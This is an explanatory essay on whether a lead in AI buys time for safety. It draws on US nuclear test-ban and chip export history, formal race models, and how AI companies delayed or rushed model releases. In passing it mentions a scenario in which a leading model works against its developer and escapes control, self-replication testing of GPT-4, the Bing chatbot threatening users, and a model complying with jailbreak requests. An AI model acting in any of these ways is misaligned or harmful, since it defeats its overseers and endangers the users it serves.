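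In October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright quickly denied any plans to resume nuclear explosions, and none had taken place by September 2026. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Trump has accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny.

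Very small nuclear tests are still hard to detect. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the agency that runs the American nuclear weapons complex, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection methods (NNSA, 2026). According to Trevithick (2026), the experiment imitated a "decoupled" test, in which a country hides a nuclear explosion by setting it off in an underground space large enough to muffle the shock. The United States alleges that China uses this method.

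### Did simulation lock in an American advantage?

There is good evidence, however, that the United States gave up test explosions but kept designing weapons. A 1994 policy review required the Energy Department to keep its ability to design, build and certify new warheads. The National Academies listed simulating "new weapons designs" among ASCI's goals.

A test ban also favours the country that has tested most. American scientists could check their computer programs against data from more than 1,000 explosions, while China had far less data. Experts interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up. A government that wanted only to preserve its lead could therefore have supported the ban.

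Defenders of the programme can point out that the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and that North Korea is the only country known to have done so this century. Simulation is also a limited substitute for testing, because scientists can check a simulation only against weapons they have already tested. The further a new design departs from those, the less they can trust it. GAO understood the test ban to mean that the United States could not certify new designs as safe and reliable.

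Both sides are partly right. The United States gave up a real method of improving its weapons, on terms that suited a country with its data and computers. This self-interest probably helped the restraint last. The legal ban lapsed in 1998 and the Senate rejected the treaty a year later, but American governments still had little to gain from testing.

### Refusing to sell the computers

Meanwhile, the United States was restricting which computers other countries could buy. During the Cold War, it and its allies coordinated their export controls (rules that forbid or license sales of a technology abroad) through a committee called CoCom, which limited sales of advanced computers to communist countries until it closed in 1994. In the 1980s the United States also refused to sell India the Cray supercomputer it wanted, offering only a less powerful one, and India set up a centre that built its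 own supercomputer, PARAM, in 1991.

From 1996, American companies needed a licence to sell a computer above 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to civilian customers in Russia or China. By 2002 the government had raised the limit to 190,000. A lower limit would have covered ordinary business machines, and buyers could link many small computers together to make a large one. ASCI used the same method, which made American supercomputers affordable but also made it harder to stop other countries from building their own.

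By August 2014 China already had the world's fastest supercomputer, Tianhe-2, which its National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) had developed using American parts, including Intel processors. The machine reached about 33 petaflops (a petaflop is 1,000 teraFLOP/s). That month the US Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to supply more chips for Chinese supercomputer projects. Intel applied and the department refused, according to CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects*.

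The department made the restriction public on 18 February 2015. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) named NUDT and three national supercomputing centres, and required a licence to supply them with anything covered by American export rules. The department's stated reason was that Tianhe-2 and its predecessor, Tianhe-1A, were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities", a category that includes designing nuclear weapons.

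American laboratories had been using supercomputers for nuclear weapons work for decades. The United States had no obligation to help China, a rival, do the same, but its refusal was in tension with the test ban, because a country that cannot simulate its weapons well has more reason to test them by exploding them. The United States did not want China to do either.

### Did the refusal produce a Chinese chip?

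In June 2016 a Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers. It reached 93 petaflops, almost three times the speed of Tianhe-2. China had designed and built all 40,960 of the machine's processors. The dates do not support the claim that the refusal had backfired, although TaihuLight looked like proof of it.

TaihuLight's processor belonged to the same family as the chip in BlueLight, a 2011 machine, according to *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* (Feldman, 2016). The earlier chip could do about 140 billion operations a second, and the new one about 3 trillion, roughly the same as Intel's latest Xeon Phi. China could hardly have designed the new chip, manufactured tens of thousands of them and built a working computer in the 22 months after Intel received its notice. Feldman thinks the embargo probably did not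 affect TaihuLight's schedule, since the machine was already due to get the new chips.

The refusal did delay Tianhe-2's upgrade and leave the machine slower than expected. Observers had expected new Intel chips to bring it to around 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight appeared. Instead, NUDT designed its own accelerator chip, and the upgraded machine had reached about 61 petaflops by 2018. The new chip also gave China a second line of domestic processors. Feldman believes the refusal led to a more concerted effort to make such chips in China, and MyJoyOnline's *Intel hit by supercomputer chip ban* reported the same expectation in 2015.

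Export denial probably hastened a policy China already had. Earlier American restrictions may have helped to start that policy, in which case denial mattered more than the events of 2015 suggest. But China also had commercial and military reasons to want its own processors, and these are hard to separate from the effect of the restrictions.

TaihuLight was weaker than its ranking implied. It had about as much memory as a Japanese machine with a ninth of its speed, and the memory was of an older, slower type. Still, Jack Dongarra, who helps compile the ranking, found that it ran large scientific programs well and was "not just a stunt machine". In April 2021 the United States restricted exports to the centre in Wuxi that hosts TaihuLight and to Chinese chip designers, including Sunway Microelectronics. It imposed broad controls on AI chips a year and a half later.

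### Two uses of the same lead

| | Simulation in place of testing | Refusing chips to China |
|---|---|---|
| How large and lasting was the lead? | Data from over 1,000 tests, which rivals could not match without testing | Better processors, roughly matched by a Chinese one in 2016 |
| Who could decide? | Congress and the president on the moratorium, the Senate on the treaty | A committee of government departments |
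| Who gained or lost by restraint? | The laboratories lost tests and gained money, computers and a new mission | Intel lost sales |
| Could others check? | Large tests yes, very small ones no | The government could track direct sales but not easily what the computers did |
| What did the rival do next? | China signed the treaty but did not ratify it | Put more effort into its own chips |

The United States needed the laboratories' cooperation to stop nuclear testing, so it paid them for it. It could refuse Intel an export licence without the company's consent and without compensating it for the lost business. Denying exports was therefore much cheaper for the government than ending testing, and much easier to begin.

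Denying exports also gave China little reason to hold back. An organisation on the export list can apply for removal and offer commitments, but the United States did not say which commitments from a Chinese military university such as NUDT would be enough. NUDT could wait for US policy to change or design its own chip.

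## The argument that a lead buys time for safety, and the models that test it

In 2015 the United States withheld chips from China to slow its weapons work. Some people want one side to stay well ahead in AI for a different reason. They think a leader that far ahead has time to be careful. Their argument has five steps.

1. Very capable AI could cause a disaster, for example by escaping its developers' control.
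2. Precautions take time, or use computing power that could have made the system more capable.
3. A developer with a rival close behind may lose first place if it stops to take them.
4. A developer with a margin can spend part of it on precautions and still arrive first.
5. Arriving first matters, because the winner can shape the rules for everyone else and a reckless winner would shape them badly.

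Anyone who accepts all five steps will want the more careful competitor to have a large lead. The fourth step is simple arithmetic, but it covers only what a leader could do. The United States was about five years ahead of the Soviet Union in testing multiple warheads and used none of that time for restraint. The argument also treats the size of the lead as fixed, although a rival may respond to attempts to widen it.

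### From Bostrom to Anthropic

The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that competing projects would skimp on safety, and that the winner might gain a "decisive strategic advantage" large enough to dominate the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, built a national strategy on similar ideas in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wanted the United States and its allies to have a "healthy lead" over China, to leave some room for safety once AI systems began to do AI research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both men for the view that the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could take over the world. If that is right, the fifth step matters a great deal, but the rival also has a strong reason to race.

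*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, presents the argument as a story with two endings. The leading American company finds signs that its best model is working against it, while a Chinese rival is only months behind. In one ending the company presses on, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other it slows down and switches to models whose reasoning people can monitor. The company stays ahead partly because the government gives it other American companies' computing power.

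In May 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading developers, made this argument in *2028*, which describes one future in which the United States has protected its compute lead and another in which China has caught up. In a neck-and-neck race, Anthropic expects companies to release models without prudent testing and governments to delay safety rules for fear of falling behind. It also thinks safety talks with China will go best if the United States has a large advantage. It wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, several times the present one. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, puts the leading country's margin at four to eight months, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

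Anthropic gives some evidence that the side in the lead is the more careful one. Only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, a model from China's DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. But Anthropic competes with Chinese companies to sell models. Its three policy recommendations are tighter chip controls, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI. These would build or use the lead, but none would reserve part of it for safety.

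### The first model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so complete safety offsets one unit of capability. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

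A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It will therefore accept second place as long as

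(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to avoid a disaster, so it chooses the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the second team to overtake:

*s* = Δ/*e* if Δ is less than *e*, and *s* = 1 otherwise.

The chance of disaster is 1 minus this number. It changes a great deal with the size of the margin:

| Enmity | Small margin (Δ = 0.1) | Large margin (Δ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
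| 0.25 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 90% | 60% |

With maximum enmity, *s* equals Δ and the leader puts exactly its margin into safety, as in the simple version of the argument. With less enmity, the leader can put in more than its margin, because the second team would rather lose than win recklessly.

Suppose complete safety would delay a developer by a year. A three-month lead is then a margin of 0.25, which leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster if enmity is 0.5 and a 75 percent chance if enmity is 1. A seven-month lead would allow complete safety if enmity is 0.5 but leave a 42 percent chance of disaster if enmity is 1. A 12-month lead would allow complete safety at any level of enmity. These figures only illustrate the formula, since nobody knows how long complete safety would take or whether it is possible.

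Halving enmity has the same effect as doubling the margin, so a leader gains nothing by doubling its margin in a way that also doubles its rival's enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study one way of lowering enmity, in which every company promises to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. Losing the race is then less bad. Suppose the winner must give away half, and companies think a donation to good causes is only 20 percent as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls by 44 percent. With a margin of 0.1 and an initial enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster drops from 80 to 64 percent. It would be hard to make sure the winner pays, since by then it might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

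More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent for two teams that know each other's capabilities and 83 percent for five. For two teams, the chance falls to 50 percent if neither knows its own capability or its rival's, because neither can tell that its rival is close enough to justify cutting corners on safety.

The model may overstate how much of its lead a developer would use for safety. It assumes that the leader wants to finish sooner only to avoid being overtaken, so the leader puts as much effort into safety as it can without falling behind. A company that earns more by releasing a better AI system might use some of its lead to improve the system instead.

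### When the follower gambles

In the 2013 model, the second team accepts defeat once the leader has chosen the right level of safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) lets the trailing side gamble instead. Two states each have one of three levels of knowledge about a dangerous technology, and a fixed chance in each period of reaching the next. A state can deploy the technology now or wait to understand it better. Deploying the most powerful version it can build gives it a better chance of winning, but also a greater chance of a disaster that harms both states. At the third level, the technology is completely safe and always works.

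The result depends on how hostile the states are to each other and how well the follower's cruder technology works. If both are low enough, nobody deploys early. At moderate levels, the follower waits until it has caught up, so a gap is safer than a tie, as supporters of a healthy lead would expect. But when hostility is high and the follower has a decent chance of winning, a gap is more dangerous than a tie. The follower cuts corners because it expects to lose otherwise, and the leader may then take more risks to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

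This is a serious problem for anyone relying on today's American lead, because a country a few months behind, with models nearly as good, looks much like a capable follower. A modest lead might only make the follower desperate, though a much larger one could still make the race safer if the follower lost any realistic chance of winning.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can increase the danger. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, they can settle on much more cautious behavior. Safety research that reduced the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore lead them to deploy a version they would otherwise have held back. Reducing the risk further would then make the race safer.

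*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each either pause or race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Unlike the 2013 model, it allows a catastrophe to be far worse than losing. When the states are nearly level, both tend to race unless they think a catastrophe would be extremely costly. When the gap is larger, it may make sense for the leader to pause while the follower keeps racing. The leader then uses its lead for safety, as the argument recommends, but the follower catches up during the pause.

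*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also provides some experimental evidence about how people behave when they are ahead. Its 338 participants played in pairs. In every round, each player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and their own unsafe choices made this more likely, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

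Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Neither result matched the preregistered hypotheses. In exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so and when they fell behind. There was weak evidence that being ahead made players more careful if they had just played safe, but this effect was statistically significant only after the analysis accounted for each player's first choice (*p* = 0.048). Being ahead did not seem to make players more careful if they had just made an unsafe choice.

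The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that leaders relax, with an important exception for leaders who got ahead by taking risks. Its stakes were small, and a setback hurt only the player who caused it. An AI disaster could harm everyone, so a company that takes risks would bear only part of the harm.

### Cheap computing power and favoured developers

A compute lead helps safety only if the leader spends some of its compute on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that each buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Performance grows with the compute spent on it raised to the power *β*, and safety with the compute spent on it raised to the power *α*. Safety also becomes harder to achieve as performance improves, at a rate *θ*.

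If a developer buys *c* times as much compute and keeps the same split, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of *c*^(*α* − *θβ*). Cheaper compute therefore makes a race between equals more dangerous when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. For example, suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and each developer quadruples its compute. Each one's odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29 percent if *θ* is 1.5 and rise by 41 percent if *θ* is 0.5. Nobody has measured *θ* well for advanced AI, so we can't tell from the model which case we are in.

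Giving cheap compute to only one developer can make the race more dangerous if the subsidy is small. A very large subsidy makes the race almost completely safe, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favoured one can concentrate on safety. This supports the case for a large lead but not for a slight one. The result also depends on the prize having a fixed size. If a more capable model is worth more in itself, the favoured developer has a reason to keep pushing even without a serious rival.

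When developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidising the less worried one is often safer than subsidising the more worried one. The worried developer will be fairly careful anyway, while its rival takes fewer risks once it feels secure. This is a problem for companies that justify their own lead by their concern for safety. Jensen and colleagues checked their findings by computer for many sets of values but did not prove them.

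### What the leader expects to happen next

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give the leader a reason not to use its lead to slow down for safety. A company's profit grows with its own capability and falls as its rival's grows. Each company can race at a top speed of 1, pause, or choose any speed in between. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is below 1. When the more capable company gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies face a risk of disaster, which would end all their profits.

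Let *α* be the rate at which profit grows with a company's own capability, *β* the rate at which it falls with the rival's, and *λ* a measure of how dangerous it is to keep racing. There are three possibilities:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the danger is too small to sustain lasting restraint.
- If *λ* lies between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing (deliberately slowing development so that safety can keep up) can be stable.
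- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable, but a race in which both companies always go at full speed is not.

In the middle range, a leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *λ* = 0.9, in which one company has a small lead and is exactly as far along as safety knowledge allows. It waits if it expects both companies to go slowly once they are level. With the same lead and the same danger, it races if it expects the rival to keep racing, because racing is then worth 0.3448 and waiting 0.3396, a gain of about 1.5 percent. A company may also get so far ahead of safety knowledge that it would lose too much by waiting for that knowledge to catch up.

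Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company can hide a new model for six months, and safety knowledge advances at half the company's top speed, it can gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed work by racing before its rival notices. At moderate levels of danger, companies can therefore sustain pacing only if they see each other's progress soon enough. Outside evaluators could help by reporting on unreleased models.

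This seems to contradict the 2013 model, in which information makes a race more dangerous. Teams in that model, by Armstrong and colleagues, choose only once, so information can only lead them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies choose repeatedly and can respond if they see a rival speeding up. This fits AI companies better, because they release new models every few months and watch each other closely. The one-off model might still apply to a final sprint in which nobody expected another round.

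### How much of the danger comes from racing

Gan (2026) tries to quantify the effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent.

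The companies race because each wants the commercial prize for arriving first and bears only part of the risk it creates. Gan estimates how much each of these two causes matters by removing it from the model. Removing the prize first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap. These figures assume a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the chance is 25 percent, they fall to 69 and 44 percent. A single company that slows down reduces risk much less than a common rule does, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

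These results depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 75 percent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from data. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on making AI more capable, then adjusted the strength of the contest until the model produced that share. The large role of the prize partly reflects this adjustment. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, no contest strength in the model produces the assumed behaviour.

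Gan's numbers can also give a rough idea of what a lead is worth. In the model, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Gan chose this rate so that a 12-month pause, with no growth in computing power, would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Using the same formulas for a pause at the start of the period gives:

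| Months of lead spent on safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 7 | 54% |
| 12 | 40% |
| 24 | 18% |

The calculation assumes that the leader then continues at full speed and that no rival causes a disaster first. If so, today's lead would reduce risk by a modest but useful amount, and the two-year lead at the top of Anthropic's range would reduce it by a large amount. The exact percentages are very uncertain because they all come from one judgement about what 12 months would achieve.

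### What safety costs a leader

Many precautions cost far less than a pause. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of proposed American safety laws. The 2025 bills mostly required large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic abilities and report dangerous results. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do such tests, at about $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about a thousandth to that cost.

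People at AI companies told Alexander that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for possible later rules, such as outside audits and devices that report a chip's location. A tenfold American compute advantage would shrink to about 9.8-fold. If world compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, that would shorten the lead by about six days. Alexander thinks even this may overstate the loss, because safety rules that make companies protect their models from theft also help preserve the lead. He argues that selling advanced chips to China would reduce the American advantage far more.

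His estimate is convincing for rules of this kind, but it measures delay mainly as a share of training costs. A rule that delayed a release by weeks could use up much of a short lead, even if complying cost little.

Large changes in how a company uses its computers delay it more. In Gan's model, halving the share of compute used for capability research lengthens the 18-month period by about four months. The delay is fairly small because the company's stock of computers keeps growing, but it is still as long as many estimates of the whole American lead. Extra safety research isn't enough by itself, either. If all three companies use 25 percent of their compute for safety instead of 5 percent but keep racing, the risk falls only from 75 to 53.6 percent.

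So a leader can easily make time for testing and disclosure, but it needs a large lead, or its rivals' cooperation, to slow down enough to change the risk very much.

### Does seeking the lead use it up?

Abiri (2025) criticises governments that give up safety rules to get ahead in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The policy makes sense only if the lead will last, the rules would seriously slow innovation, and the extra speed makes the country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. He doubts the lead will last because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. A country that removes its safety rules may therefore get only a few months' advantage, and its rivals are likely to remove their own rules too.

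The lead looks larger when measured in months than in percentage points, and Anthropic thinks the United States could make it last by closing the gaps in its chip controls and stopping distillation. But neither reply justifies removing safety rules, and someone who wants a lead so that there is time for safety work should agree with Abiri on that.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make a more basic objection, which builds on the last two's *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence, but an American attempt to get there first may turn it into the rival the United States fears. Another country's AI is harder to assess than its missiles and aircraft, which can be counted, so each government may fear that the other is close to a decisive advantage. That fear could make war more likely and encourage both to skimp on safety. A larger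 American lead might make China more afraid, so that, in the terms of the 2013 model, enmity would rise with the lead.

Anthropic describes the Chinese government as highly motivated to lead in AI, and notes that Beijing started its main chip programmes years before the American export controls. This suggests the reply that if China would race anyway, the United States would simply give up its lead by holding back. But a country can want its own chips for many reasons, so those programmes are weak evidence of a race to superintelligence. They are better evidence that China would keep closing the compute gap whatever the United States did.

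Alexander is closer to the critics on the facts. He thinks most Chinese leaders do not believe in superintelligence and plan to stay a year or two behind in models while getting ahead in robots, drones and factories. He concludes that the United States has enough of a lead to adopt safety rules but should still protect its advantage in chips. The critics could accept his conclusion about safety rules. Their objection is stronger against an all-out race than against keeping an existing lead and giving up part of it to gain time for safety.

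The disagreement is partly about how China would respond to American caution. Alexander notes that people in China are also debating whether they can put safety first without losing to the United States. He thinks a visible American commitment to safety might strengthen the cautious side of that debate. None of these race models includes such a debate within a rival, since each treats a state or company as a single player with fixed aims.

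## How leading AI companies used their time ahead, 2018–2025

Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each held back a language model (a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word) that was about as good as, or better than, any the public could use. All three cited safety, usually along with other reasons.

| Model | Company had it by | Public release | Wait | What had changed |
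|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 | February 2019 | November 2019 | 9 months | Other developers had released larger models |
| Google's LaMDA | May 2021 | March 2023, in the chatbot Bard | 22 months | ChatGPT threatened Google's search business |
| Anthropic's Claude | Spring 2022 | March 2023 | Almost a year | The public already had ChatGPT |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months | OpenAI had finished its tests |

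### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI was still a nonprofit when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model on 40 gigabytes of internet text. It withheld the full model, citing "concerns about malicious applications" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), and published a version 8 percent of the size. In May, according to MIT Technology Review, it switched to a "staged release" of increasingly large versions. It published one about a quarter of the full size, then one about half the full size in August, and the whole model in November.

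OpenAI used the time to study misuse with outside researchers. A group at Cornell surveyed people on the credibility of GPT-2's writing. People rated the full model 6.91 out of 10 and the half-size version 6.72, so withholding only the largest version would have prevented little harm. OpenAI also published a tool for detecting text that GPT-2 had written.

For a while other developers followed OpenAI's example. OpenAI reported that Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of a similar model called GROVER. This was an early case of a leader setting a standard, but nobody had to follow it. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own full-size copy of GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud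 computing.

By November, as OpenAI acknowledged, others had released larger language models. The company still kept to its timetable, to give developers an example of a complete staged release, but the last three months of delay could have done little to protect the public.

OpenAI also gave up little by delaying GPT-2, which was not a product. It had less to gain commercially from holding back GPT-2 than from holding back any later model, so this is the clearest case of a delay for safety, though some researchers thought the company had exaggerated the danger to get attention. OpenAI's motives were more mixed in 2020, when it sold access to GPT-3 over the internet without publishing the model. This let it cut off abusers and also earn money.

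### Google's unreleased chatbots

Google described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and announced a more capable one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but released neither. Two of the engineers behind them, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted a public demonstration. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives refused because the chatbots did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness.

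Google spent part of its time ahead on safety. Its researchers asked people to label LaMDA's answers as safe or unsafe, trained the model on those labels, and taught it to check facts against outside sources. In August 2022 Google let small groups of users try a few restricted demonstrations.

Google had commercial reasons for caution too. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told staff in December 2022 that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Google also earned most of its money from advertisements, many of them beside search results, and a chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to look at those results.

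OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a month the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January the newspaper reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and to approve products faster. Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023 with an advertisement in which the chatbot gave a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. Two days later, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value. Bard opened to the public on 21 March.

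Chatbots still made up facts and repeated biases from their training data, the problems Google had given as reasons to wait. Its concerns may have been sincere, but Google acted on them only until a rival's popular chatbot made waiting riskier. The delay had also led De Freitas and Shazeer to leave in 2021 and found Character.AI. In 2024, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the start-up's technology and brought them back.

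### Claude in 2022

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the rest of the field. One result was Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

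By then ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Anthropic had given up a chance to be first, but nobody can say what that chance was worth, because it was a young company and might not have had the computers or staff to serve so many people. Hardly anyone, including OpenAI, expected a chatbot to become so popular so quickly, so Anthropic probably seemed to be giving up less at the time than it does now. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, even though it gives a company more influence over how others behave.

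Anthropic's decision to delay releasing Claude is the best example before 2026 of a company giving up a commercial advantage for safety. But the delay didn't slow the field for long, because OpenAI released ChatGPT about half a year after Anthropic had trained Claude.

### Seven months with GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it months later, on the same day that Anthropic released Claude. Before the release, OpenAI hired more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, checked whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself, and found it could not do so effectively. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to comply with requests for forbidden content. That figure compares two different models, so it does not show how much of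 the improvement came from the extra months.

OpenAI also asked forecasters how the release might affect competition between AI companies. They predicted that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly would reduce the pressure to go faster. OpenAI published this forecast but released the model in March.

The work also made GPT-4 a better product, since customers want fewer false statements as much as safety researchers do. The restraint also had large gaps. OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which ran on an older model, midway through the wait. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, five weeks before the official release. In long conversations, the Bing chatbot threatened some users and told a journalist that it loved him.

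### Shorter tests

OpenAI spent much less time testing its later models. The Washington Post reported that safety staff had about a week to test GPT-4o before its release in May 2024. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days for some evaluations, compared with several months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work.

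OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly through automated tests. This is plausible up to a point, because a new model often resembles the last one and testers know where to look. But automated tests mostly cover dangers people have already thought of, and presumably nobody had thought of the ones that took two months to find in GPT-4.

Competition had also increased. In 2022 OpenAI could test GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it because no rival offered the public anything comparable. By 2025, Google, Anthropic, xAI and China's DeepSeek were releasing strong models every few months, and a seven-month test would have lasted longer than OpenAI's lead. This fits the models of the AI race in which a smaller lead leaves less room for precautions. But the reports rely on anonymous sources and cover only one company, so they are weak evidence about the whole industry.

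### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

Informal restraint had not lasted, but by then the companies also had written rules. The oldest is in OpenAI's charter of April 2018. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. AGI here means AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people. The promise would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

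The promise applies when OpenAI is behind, but it could also make a leader safer. In the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader cuts corners because the second team might overtake it. If the second team would help instead, a careful leader could take all the precautions it wanted. This works only if the leader believes the promise, and the charter gives it few reasons to. OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close the rival is to AGI, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. It is also unclear whom OpenAI should assist if several careful companies are about equally close.

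In 2023 OpenAI was still citing its charter's conditional promise to assist a rival as a safeguard against racing, along with a cap on what its investors could earn. It abolished the cap when it restructured in 2025. The new principles it published in April 2026 left out the promise (Euronews, 2026), although the charter on its website still contained it in June. OpenAI has never announced that any rival met the conditions for assistance.

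OpenAI's leaders have also become more positive about competition. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that, from a commercial point of view, "competition drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power. These statements do not cancel the charter, but a company that thinks competition protects the public has a good argument for continuing to compete.

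### OpenAI's rule for careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards they require. The version of 15 April 2025 added a clause about rivals. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". Before doing so it would:

- confirm that the risks in the world had really changed;
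- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The reasoning is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from one model, a second model with weaker safeguards adds less risk, while its developer loses customers by keeping strict ones. But the worse the rival behaves, the easier the third condition is to meet. The fourth requires standards only just above the rival's, so if several companies had the same rule, one reckless release could lower standards at all of them. Critics quoted by Fortune (2025) included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks.

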